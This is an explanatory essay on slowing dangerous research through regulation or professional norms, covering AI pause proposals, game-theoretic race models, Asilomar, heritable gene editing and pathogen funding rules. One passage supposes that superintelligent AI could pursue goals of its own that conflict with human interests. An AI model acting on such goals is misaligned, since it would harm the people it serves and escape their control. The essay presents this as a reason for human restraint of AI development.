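# Slowing Dangerous Research by Regulation or by Norms: Gaming, Reversibility and Public Support

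## What it means to slow dangerous research, and who can do it

Governments and scientists have each tried many times to delay, redirect or stop research because its results could do wide harm. In 1954 the United States classed cryptography, the science of codes, as a munition alongside tanks and missiles, and made it a federal crime to export it without approval. In 1974 a group of American biologists published a letter, which had no legal force, asking other researchers to postpone certain genetic engineering experiments until someone had worked out how to do them safely. Similar disputes have followed over experiments that make viruses more dangerous, schemes to cool the climate artificially and, in the 2020s, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

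The biologists were trying to set up a norm, a shared expectation about what researchers should not do. People uphold a norm through reputation, conscience and refusal to cooperate with those who break it. The export controls were a rule, a written requirement that a government or funder can enforce with a penalty. In practice, norms and rules overlap. The scientist in China who edited the genes of babies broke a norm that researchers in many countries shared, and he also went to prison.

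### What counts as slowing

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts distinguishes several meanings of "slowing". Her subject is AI, but the distinctions hold for any field. Slowing can mean that everything in a field moves more slowly, as would happen if funding for AI fell. It can also mean moving people and money from the work that leads most directly to danger into something else. Grace also includes halting a category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. She notes that such a halt might never end if a system is dangerous by its nature. A halt, with or without an end date, is usually called a moratorium.

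Slowing research in general takes very little judgement. Grace thinks badly informed regulation does this quite well, usually by accident, because there are many more ways to obstruct an activity than to help it. But indiscriminate obstruction also slows useful work.

A halt requires much more, because someone has to decide where the forbidden category ends and when the evidence is good enough to lift the ban. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide halt on advanced AI under which development could resume once humanity had "justified confidence" that it would not cause a catastrophe. Much would then depend on who decides whether that confidence is justified. Narrow systems, such as those for problems in biology and medicine, would continue during the halt, and the list of permitted activities would grow as understanding improved.

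### Who can act

Grace lists several ordinary ways to slow a technology, though she suspects that people usually picture either terrorism or an implausibly good global agreement. Researchers can decline to do the work and try to persuade funders and hardware makers not to support it. Laboratories can agree in advance on the circumstances in which they would pause. A journal can certify that a result exists but withhold the details, roughly as nuclear physicists arranged around 1940. The actors below are ordered from the most centralized to the most dispersed.

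| Actor | What it can withhold | How it can punish |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Legal permission, public money | Creates offences and sets the penalties |
| Regulator | Licences, approvals, export permits | Fines, closure, loss of a licence |
| Public funder | Grants | Ends a grant, turns down later applications |
| Intelligence service | Secret information | Hardly at all by itself; it tells those who can |
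| Journal | Publication, and the credit that comes with it | Retracts a paper, refuses later ones |
| Company | Jobs, materials, computing power | Dismisses staff, cuts off customers |
| Professional community | Collaboration, invitations, references | Damage to a reputation |
| Campaigners | Their goodwill | Bad publicity, boycotts, lawsuits, pressure on politicians |

Funders, journals, suppliers and employers are gatekeepers, meaning that research needs their cooperation. The intelligence service differs from them because its main job is to find out who is doing what research, including hidden research (the intelligence function). Without that knowledge, the other actors don't know whom to refuse or punish.

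Dispersed control is the restraint of a field by many separate actors, none of whom has legal authority over it. For example, a researcher might lose an invitation, then a co-author, then a job offer, without anyone having ordered it.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan at the other extreme. The paper is about how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI if they came to think further development unacceptably risky. Under the plan, states would gather every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres and track chip production to ensure that new chips went only there. They would also restrict research that makes AI more generally capable or makes it easier to train a model on scattered machines. People could keep using existing models. A journal or professional society could do almost none of this.

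Most serious proposals combine regulation with norms. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban research that advances AI capabilities or makes AI chips more efficient. It is modelled partly on American export law, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export that may require a government licence. The drafters also count on social pressure. They reason that most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed, so putting the work outside accepted norms would probably have a real effect. If they are right, much of a ban's effect could come from researchers who comply without ever being inspected.

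### Gameability, reversibility and public support

Three questions are useful for comparing one kind of control with another.

Gameability is how easily an actor can satisfy the wording of a restraint while defeating its purpose. Suppose a law sets a threshold, so that it applies only to clusters of AI chips above a certain size. A developer could avoid the law by spreading the same chips over many small sites, if training still works that way. This is why the draft treaty and the plan for monitored data centres both restrict research on distributed training.

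Reversibility applies both to a restraint on research and to the harm it is meant to prevent. A funder that stops paying for one kind of experiment can start again next year, but nobody can take back a method for making a virus more contagious once a journal has published it.

Public support means that enough people want a precaution for it to become and remain law. It depends on how dangerous people think something is (risk perception), which can differ a good deal from expert estimates. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and the country closed its reactors.

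### Whether to slow research at all

Grace begins by arguing that restraint is common. She lists technologies that she guesses have large economic value but that safety or ethical concerns have held back, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. She also thinks profit motivates people less than is commonly assumed. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

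Grace's other main claim is that coordination doesn't need a central organizer. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand because hardly anyone wants to eat it. People who like Victorian dress still don't wear it in the street because doing so would break a social convention. Some norms hold even though few people believe in the reasons for them. A core of believers shames those who break the norm, others join in for fear of being shamed themselves, and the pressure grows. Laws can converge in a similar way, with many countries passing much the same restriction because they have the same interests. Grace's example is the genetic manipulation of humans, which countries barely pursue although, to her knowledge, they never explicitly agreed to avoid it. She also uses simple games to dispute that AI is an arms race at all. She could go either way on whether any attempt to slow AI in the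 near term is a good idea, but tentatively guesses that it is.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) bluntly put the opposite view in *The future of AI is already written*. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement, so they have a stake in the answer. They argue that technologies follow from their prerequisites and appear soon after those are in place, no matter who is there to invent them. For example, Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different sides of the Atlantic. They explain the apparent counterexample of nuclear power by saying that countries could give it up because coal and gas did nearly the same job for nearly the same price. Cloning, another apparent counterexample, has been feasible for only about a generation and, they say, would take decades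 to give any country an advantage. They say prohibition fails where a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, as the American campaign against strong encryption did within five years in the 1990s.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so their case is little evidence of what happens when people do try, and penicillin fits poorly with the claim that invention follows promptly once it is possible. Barnett and his co-authors offer nuclear weapons as the true test, but the evidence there is mixed. Several countries built them, while states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, replied to the essay in *Technocalvinism*, where he rejects total determinism and argues that people can steer which technologies come first.

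The two camps disagree less about whether technology can be slowed than their titles suggest. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil accept that bans delay technology, and Grace mostly wants delay. She doubts that anyone will avoid artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can) forever, and asks whether a couple of years would be worth a huge effort. They disagree mainly about the value of those years. Grace thinks they would allow more safety research and give politics and public opinion a chance to change, while Barnett and his colleagues object that people would go without medical cures that might have extended billions of lives.

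A more moderate objection is that restraint can work but may not be desirable. Technological progress has been the main force behind human prosperity, so on this view anyone who wants to stop a technology carries a heavy burden of proof. Many popular complaints about AI, such as lost jobs or infringed copyright, do not meet it, because similar complaints would have counted against a large share of the inventions that people are now glad to have. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Grace's own list. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. This is good evidence that a regulator can hold back a valuable technology for thirty years, and a fair reason to be nervous about letting regulators restrict more technologies.

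*Pausing AI is progress* replies that the good record of past inventions is a poor guide to superintelligent AI, which would differ in kind from every earlier technology because it could have goals of its own that conflict with human interests. This is a serious answer if the premise is right, but it does not apply to a virus experiment, where the case for restraint has to rest on how likely that experiment is to cause harm and how much harm it could do.

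Grace has since attacked the presumption itself, objecting in *We can prevent progress conceptual clarity and inspiration* that "progress" conflates the growth of technical knowledge and tools with life getting better, when the dispute is over whether the first brings the second. Some commenters were not persuaded. One held that slowing AI is useless unless safety research keeps its pace, and suspected that government red tape might slow safety research most of all. A separate worry is that a pause could lead to sudden progress later. Another commenter accepted that societies can stop some technologies but thought AI was a bad candidate, because the extreme risk had little political salience and no scientific consensus, an effective policy would have massive economic costs, and coordination would have to be global and fast. This commenter said no case on Grace's list combined all of these.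 The reply was that past cases are adequate precedents for the costs and coordination, and that salience and consensus only reflect how many people the argument has persuaded so far. That seems right, but it makes restraint depend on persuading people who are not yet convinced.

### Surveys of past restraint

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from Grace's organisation AI Impacts, is the most systematic attempt to find out how often people have turned down a tempting technology. It collects cases where an actor could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of downsides that would have fallen on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching earlier writing, then pick a promising one and work through a standard set of questions.

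AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* covers three investigated cases, with rough estimates of the value forgone in each. The estimate for geoengineering is $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The estimate for nuclear power is $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The estimate for vaccine challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers, is $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives for COVID-19. A longer list of plausible cases, from airships to the use of nuclear explosions in construction, has yet to be investigated.

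Because the researchers looked for cases of restraint, their examples can show that it happens and what was given up, but not how often it happens. They may also have missed cases, since a weapon that nobody built leaves few records. The large sums are mostly gains to society. No single drug company would have received the whole value of an earlier COVID-19 vaccine, so the temptation that anyone resisted was probably much smaller than those sums.

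Other surveys are narrower. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, picked six cases that involved protest, researched each for two to four hours, and disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* covers a single case, the European campaign against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, chosen because powerful companies were also keen to deploy that technology. Scholars of AI governance rely heavily on nuclear history. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, though some also conclude from it that a disruptive technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible.

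The reasons researchers find for abandoning AI systems depend heavily on where they look. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal". They got 143 hits and discarded 52, mostly because no AI system had actually been abandoned. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the remaining 91 cases, outside feedback such as public backlash in 48, and legal concerns in 38. Organisations had already deployed 77 of the 91 systems, as one would expect in a database built from public reports of things going wrong. Chappidi and Singh then surveyed practitioners and received 28 usable responses, which described 12 abandoned projects. The most common reasons for abandoning these were development difficulties, which included poor data and models that didn't perform well enough.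 The sample is tiny, but it includes projects that were abandoned before the public heard of them. The practitioners also described five systems that they thought their organisations should have dropped but didn't.

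## How professional norms restrain research

Some practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey thought their organisations should have dropped a project, but that belief alone did not stop any projects. When private doubts become a norm, someone typically names a danger, respected people in the field endorse restraint, gatekeepers adopt it, and those who carry on regardless lose standing.

### From a warning to a norm

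Insiders are well placed to give the first warning, because they know what their colleagues are planning long before a regulator does. Fields differ a lot in whether insiders speak up. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, observes that worries about the safety and security of pathogen research have usually come from outside the field, from specialists in biosecurity or epidemiology. By contrast, some of the biologists who warned in 2024 against building mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules) had been working towards it themselves.

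How much a scientist risks by refusing an experiment also depends on rank. A doctoral student in the natural sciences depends on the head of the laboratory for money, materials and the direction of the work, so refusing can end the student's career. A famous scientist risks much less and gives everyone else an excuse to refuse too. Sundaram wants universities to treat ethical responsibility as a core part of scientific training, which would help a student get round an unsympathetic supervisor.

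Gatekeepers then turn opinion into practical obstacles. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* reports that large pharmaceutical companies used their purchasing power to press synthetic DNA manufacturers to screen orders and customers. The drug companies had public reputations to protect, and the manufacturers needed their business. Biology journals also tried several times between 2001 and 2011 to restrict the publication of research that might help someone make a weapon. Loke rates their success as low to moderate.

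The last step is the penalty, which is mostly informal. Sundaram interviewed amateur biologists who work in community laboratories. Many of these laboratories make a code of ethics a condition of membership. Some interview applicants and require people to work in pairs or groups, where others can see what they are doing. Members therefore have good reason to behave responsibly and to let others see it. These rules do not restrain amateurs who never apply to join.

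### Making a field disreputable on purpose

People disagree about whether anyone can start this process deliberately. One reviewer of Grace's essay recalled a short conversation in July 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who was among the first to warn that AI could kill everyone. The reviewer had wished aloud that people could make dangerous work seem embarrassing, but no longer remembered whether the work was making AI more capable or gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. As the reviewer remembered it, Yudkowsky answered that human psychology doesn't work like that. The reviewer later disagreed and blamed the present culture around those fields rather than human psychology. Genetically engineering humans strikes many people as distasteful, but it might have seemed glamorous if history had gone a little differently.

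This example shows that attitudes to a field could have been different, but it doesn't show that anybody chose them. Grace's examples don't show this either. She thinks stigma slows scientific research into intelligence, and expects it to keep reputable scientists away from health treatments that look unscientific, but she doesn't describe anyone who planned it in either case. The two genetic cases below are better evidence, since identifiable people set out to create a norm and wrote down what they wanted. But their aims were quite narrow. Recombinant DNA research never became embarrassing, and only certain experiments were off limits for a while. So Yudkowsky may well be right about whole fields but wrong about particular experiments.

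Stigma, like badly informed regulation, is easy to apply and likely to slow harmless work as well as dangerous work. Grace points out that people can hold back genetic engineering simply by disliking it.

A campaign by outsiders might also turn a field's researchers against it. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected attempts to slow AI through regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies and Luddites. She replies that most AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world either, and that about half of those surveyed were more pessimistic than she was. Her reply is fair, but a researcher can think a field is dangerous and still resent being shamed for working in it.

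### When restraint needs no enforcement

The threat of losing standing deters only people who would otherwise want to do the work. Grace's race games show how the temptation to do it changes with the danger.

Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If only one player builds, that player takes 10 units from the other. But if either player builds, everything is destroyed with probability p, and each player then loses 10 units. Grace works through the cases where p is 0, 1 and 0.5. The general formulas and thresholds below follow arithmetically from her payoffs.

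A player who builds alone loses 1 for building, loses another 10 if there is a catastrophe, which has probability p, and otherwise takes 10 from the other player. The expected payoff is −1 − 10p + 10(1 − p), or 9 − 20p. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, so each expects −1 − 10p. A player who abstains while the other builds loses 10 whether or not there is a catastrophe, because without one the rival takes 10.

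| Your choice | The other player abstains | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |
| Abstain | 0 | −10 |

If the other player abstains, building is worthwhile only when 9 − 20p is above 0, or p is below 0.45. If the other player builds, building is better when −1 − 10p is above −10, or p is below 0.9. So when p is below 0.45, each player should build regardless of what the other does, and the result is an ordinary arms race. When p is between 0.45 and 0.9, each should match the other's choice. When p is above 0.9, each should abstain regardless of what the other does.

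When p is above 0.9, a norm against building needs no enforcement, as long as people know the danger. Between the two thresholds, restraint holds if each player trusts the other enough, and the trust needed depends heavily on p. A player does better by building if the chance that the other will build is above (20p − 9)/10p. At p = 0.8 that is 87.5%, so restraint is sturdy. At Grace's p = 0.5 it is only 20%, so a fairly mild suspicion could set off a race that neither side wants. Talking to the other side is therefore very valuable in this range. Grace observes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining its AI industry, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

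When p is below 0.45, the norm needs a penalty to keep players from building. At p = 0.2, a player gains 5 by building while the other refrains, so a loss of standing worth more than 5 would be enough to keep both from building, provided each trusted the other to refrain. The loss would have to be worth more than 7 to stop a player whose rival was already building.

Grace says that the numbers are made up and that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. Suppose the catastrophe is a loss of 100 instead of 10. The lower threshold then drops from 0.45 to about 0.08, while the upper one stays at 0.9 because a player whose rival builds faces the same catastrophe whether or not they build too. This matters because the median machine learning researcher in the survey Grace cites gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. That estimate is well inside the arms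 race range on her original payoffs, but right at its edge with the larger loss.

Another assumption is that a second builder adds no danger. If each project carried its own independent risk, the upper threshold in the original game would fall to about 0.68. Players also act on their own estimates of the risk, which may differ widely. One player who is confident that the risk is low will build, and a moderately worried rival will then build too.

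The games support Grace's modest claim that AI isn't obviously an arms race, but they don't prove that it isn't one. She takes the point further with a spreadsheet in which two players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one setting, AI that its makers have failed to align with human values has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre outcome. The rival puts all its effort into speed, and putting all of yours into safety would cut your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. Your best choice in the model is still to work only on safety, because half of your safety work also protects the rival's system. This result depends heavily on the rival using that work, which Grace's friends doubted when she argued with them. She thinks the models probably aren't very good, but better than the intuition that one must race.

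A lead in AI may also be worth less than competitors suppose. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that such leads do not last, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A short-lived lead would be worth less than the 10 units in Grace's game, which weakens the temptation to build. But a closer rival may also frighten people more.

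### When one laboratory is enough

A research norm usually has to hold among many laboratories. If each of n laboratories has an independent chance q of breaking the norm, the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 20 laboratories at 5% each, that is about 64%. To reduce it to 10%, each laboratory's chance would have to fall to about 0.5%.

This weakest-link problem arises only when a single breach is enough to do the harm, as when one laboratory publishes a recipe for a dangerous virus. If the aim is merely to slow a field down, getting 19 laboratories out of 20 to hold back is a great success. The formula also assumes that laboratories decide independently, but in practice they watch each other, so breaches are likely to cluster.

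In the weakest-link problem, it doesn't matter whether the culprit is driven by money, rivalry or ambition. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a different problem, in which everyone means well. Several people could each take some step on their own, and each would take it only if it seemed good for the world. Their estimates of its value contain honest errors. If the step is harmful, the person who overestimates its value most will take it, and the more people there are, the larger the greatest overestimate tends to be. For example, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

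The formula for the curse is the same as before, but q is now the chance that a well-meaning person misjudges. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the true value of the step is −1 and people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone then has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead, and with four people the chance that at least one does is about half.

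The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Punishment deters a lab that wants money or fame, but it may do little to deter somebody who sincerely believes that the world will benefit and who may accept being punished. For honest error, Bostrom and colleagues propose that people share their evidence, require a higher estimate of the benefit before they act, or let the group decide. On their assumptions, two people who can't communicate should each act only if the step seems worth more than 0.54, and four people only if it seems worth more than 1. The bias towards acting would also vanish if only the tallest person who could take the step were allowed to decide. Bostrom and colleagues don't expect such an arbitrary rule to catch on, and a majority vote does better.

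Voting raises the question of who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people lack the means to take the step only because they once judged it a bad idea. If only those with the means vote, the result is biased towards going ahead. This is a serious problem for a research field, since the people most worried about a line of work are likely to have left it or never joined. Requiring unanimous consent would create the same curse in reverse, because one excessively gloomy person could block a good project.

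Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour conformity. Lone dissenters started much of what people now count as progress, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably never have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, if he had deferred to the other officials who could have leaked them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to support its case. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that scholars of the past were too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone did some good. Science now rewards originality, which may have removed the deference that offset this bias. Their answer is plausible, but nobody has counted the cases. It is also easier to accept for a released virus that nobody can take back than for a leaked document.

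### Recombinant DNA

The best-known attempt to let a field decide together began in June 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a planned experiment to a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor. She wanted to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), her instructor, Robert Pollack, recalls fearing that the experiment might cause cancer in people. He contacted Berg to insist that it stop. Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz, who already had misgivings about genetic engineering, told him that she would not go on.

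Her decision didn't hold back the technique for long. In 1973 John Morrow, a student in the same laboratory, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone animal DNA in bacteria. Biologists who heard about the new methods at a conference that year wrote publicly to the American science academies to ask for a study of the hazards. In July 1974 Berg and colleagues published their letter asking for a pause until an international conference could meet. The pause covered experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Nobody had been harmed, and Berg later said that no data either showed or ruled out a risk to health. Sundaram writes that, as far as anyone can tell, researchers observed the pause.

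About 150 molecular biologists attended the conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, along with some journalists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the participants agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment and match it to the estimated risk. In practice this meant secure laboratories for riskier work and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants also recommended putting off the most dangerous experiments for longer. Loke notes that James Watson, Cohen and Boyer voted against the recommendations, although all three had signed the 1974 letter.

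Their colleagues acted partly out of fear of regulation. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg recalling that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* reports that participants worried about "heavy legislation" from Congress if they failed to agree. This threat probably helped a great deal, because it gave even biologists who thought the danger was imaginary a reason to go along. It also makes Asilomar a poor example of a norm working alone.

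The norm became a rule in 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into the NIH Guidelines. Every institution that takes NIH money has to comply, and companies that took none complied voluntarily, according to Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, describe EMBO, the European biologists' own organisation, as central to the guidelines on both sides of the ocean. As researchers learned that the risks were smaller than they had feared, NIH relaxed the rules. It exempted some kinds of experiment, removed duplicate reviews and passed more of the administration to others, while extending the guidelines to gene therapy and the release of modified organisms, according to *Policy and Governance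 Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. *Pathogen Security* credits this flexibility to the use of guidelines instead of statute, and says that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting early. No federal law followed, although the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work in 1976.

Imperiale and Casadevall call the episode a remarkable success, but Yi sees little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and claimed that owning the patent would help to control how people used the technique. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. In the commercial race that followed to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, breached the new rules.

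Perhaps both are right. The pause lasted about seven months, covered a short list of experiments and ended with a conference already planned, so nobody had to give up much. It was never tested by years of competition for a valuable product, and when that competition came, somebody broke the rules. The breach did no known harm because the feared microbes proved to be largely imaginary, so the case provides little evidence of how such a norm would perform against a real danger.

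The organisers also kept their agenda narrow, leaving out biological warfare and gene therapy. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that they had turned the issue into a technical problem with a technical fix. An agreement among scientists who worked openly could not restrain the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, which was taking up the same techniques.

### Heritable genome editing

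A heritable edit is a change to the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm that passes to later generations. *Governing with public engagement* traces the rules of caution for heritable editing back to Asilomar, especially the expectation that researchers do laboratory and animal studies before human trials, work openly, and let the public review their proposals. *Splicing Life*, a 1982 report by an American presidential commission, added a boundary between treating a patient's own cells and making heritable changes.

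When the gene-editing tool CRISPR made heritable edits practical, some of the same people tried to repeat their 1970s call for restraint. *Trust in Science* notes that they included leaders of the earlier call, who referred to Asilomar as the "original discussions". In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in the clinic until the safety problems had been solved and there was broad agreement in society that the use was appropriate. Laboratory work could continue. The statement had no legal force, and in 2017 a committee of the American science academies softened it by accepting that trials might be permissible under strict conditions.

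In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had learned of his plans beforehand. Professional norms led some of them to try to talk him out of it, but were too weak to make any of them report him or raise a public alarm.

After He Jiankui created gene-edited babies, the scientific community quickly and almost unanimously condemned him. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting an edited human embryo a crime. The case partly fits the unilateralist's curse, since He claimed to be helping the children and families like theirs, although he also stood to become very famous. The response may have deterred others, but it could not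 undo the edits to the children's genes.

In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists, including two pioneers of CRISPR, called for a fixed-term global moratorium on heritable genome editing, after which each country could decide for itself. Others in the field disliked the word "moratorium" and preferred to write standards for eventual use. By 2025 the pressure to proceed was coming from companies. American start-ups, including Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to develop embryo editing, and Preventive raised about $30 million while promising not to go ahead unless research showed the method to be safe. In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

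These companies are harder for a professional norm to restrain than He Jiankui was. A firm with private investors can do without a public grant, a journal or a university post, but it still needs doctors, a fertility clinic and a country where the procedure is legal. In the United States, the main obstacle is a federal budget provision that stops the drug regulator from considering any application for such a trial. Congress has renewed the provision since 2015. Professional disapproval makes it easier for Congress to keep doing so, but if Congress stopped, restraining these companies would depend much more on disapproval alone.

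### Conditions for scientific self-governance

Loke looked for general conditions that make this kind of restraint more likely. Loke collected 20 possible cases, spent one or two hours on each, and kept six that resembled AI development and had enough written about them. Five conditions seemed to help: the danger is salient, the government looks ready to step in, the field is small, gatekeepers support the effort, and scientists with strong credentials endorse it. The most successful efforts had all or nearly all of these to a high degree. The five conditions apply to the two genetic cases roughly as follows.

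| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Heritable editing, 2015–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Salient danger | A planned experiment with a tumour virus | Edited embryos, then edited children |
| Government ready to step in | Fear of laws from Congress | Bans already in many countries |
| Small field | Much of it could meet in one place | A cheap tool in laboratories worldwide |
| Support from gatekeepers | Journals, academies, then NIH | Journals and universities, but not all investors |
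| Credentialed scientists | Berg, David Baltimore and others | Berg and Baltimore again, with pioneers of CRISPR |

Loke acknowledges that six cases, several of them from biotechnology, can't establish which conditions matter most. The physicists who tried to keep nuclear research from Germany in 1939–40 succeeded without any threat of regulation, so that condition isn't always necessary. The failures are consistent with the list. An effort in nanotechnology failed when the risk wasn't salient, and one in synthetic biology failed when it had no gatekeepers. Governments don't always strengthen a norm when they take it over. After the makers of synthetic DNA agreed on standards for screening orders, the American health department published its own guidance, which was weaker than either of the private standards.

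The conditions also conflict with each other. When a field is young, it is small, but its danger is still hypothetical and easy to dismiss. By the time something alarming has happened, the field may involve thousands of researchers and a lot of money. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Loke cites, argued in 2004 that a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's would already be far harder to reach because the research community was much larger and competition more intense.

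For AI, Loke suggests getting around this by counting only the groups trying to build artificial general intelligence, who are far fewer than AI researchers as a whole. Grace similarly guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence for this.

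## How governments restrain research through funding rules and law

Norms restrain only people who care what their colleagues think. Governments can compel the others, but only through a legal instrument that applies to them. For dangerous pathogen research, the United States has relied mainly on conditions attached to federal grants. These bind grant recipients but don't cover most research funded by companies, charities and private donors.

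### Four legal instruments

| Instrument | How it works | Whom it reaches | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding condition | Grant holders accept limits in exchange for money | Grant holders and their institutions, at home and abroad | Work that someone else pays for |
| Licence | Researchers need permission to hold a material or use a method | Anyone in the country who handles what the licence covers | Materials and methods not yet on the list |
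| Ban | A law makes the activity an offence | Everyone under that country's law | Secret work and work in other countries |
| Liability | Victims, or a government that someone has deceived, can sue afterwards | Anyone they can identify who is able to pay | Harm that is untraceable or too large to pay for |

Anyone in the United States who wants to hold a virus, bacterium or toxin on the federal list of "select agents" must already register with the government, a kind of licence that is required whoever is paying for the work. The weakness of this system is that it doesn't cover a new organism until an official adds it to the list. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by congressional auditors, the health department added certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses only in November 2021.

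Liability law is poorly suited to pandemics. Someone who caught an escaped virus would have to prove which laboratory it came from, and people still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. No laboratory could pay for the damage a pandemic causes, so the threat of a lawsuit deters laboratories much less than the possible damage would justify.

A ban could cover every laboratory in the country, but it would need an act of Congress. Even the bills that members introduced in early 2025 mostly concerned federal funding. One would have stopped grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function experiments, and two others would have set up an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk work.

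A president can impose a funding condition without Congress. The condition can also apply to work done abroad under a grant, where an American licence or ban usually has no force. But a company that takes no federal money can ignore it, and in the past a university could too if it paid for an experiment from another source. After an experiment with the COVID-19 virus at Boston University caused an outcry in 2022, university officials said that the federal rules on risky research did not apply because the study was not federally funded, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. Gillum and Vogel (2022) complained that the government rushes to respond every few years when such an experiment makes headlines, but never systematically learns from earlier ones.

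No single federal body assesses the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones. GAO has recommended that one do so, but the government had not acted on this by December 2025.

### The bird flu experiments

Current American rules stem from a dispute that began in 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. H5N1 can kill people who catch it from birds but spreads poorly between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered its genes until it could travel through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans.

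Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that bird flu researchers then voluntarily stopped this kind of work until January 2013. The biologists who paused before Asilomar stopped before anyone had done the experiments they feared, but here the virus already existed. The pause delayed further experiments but didn't keep the method secret, because journals published both studies in 2012, while the pause was still on.

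The two sides still disagree about the value of such experiments. Supporters say the ferret studies identified mutations that could let H5N1 spread between people, so health agencies know which changes to look for. This matters more now that the virus has spread to American dairy cattle. Between 2024 and December 2025, the United States confirmed 41 human cases linked to dairy herds. Opponents reply that nobody knows whether a laboratory-made strain will ever arise in nature, and that companies develop vaccines against the threats that actually appear.

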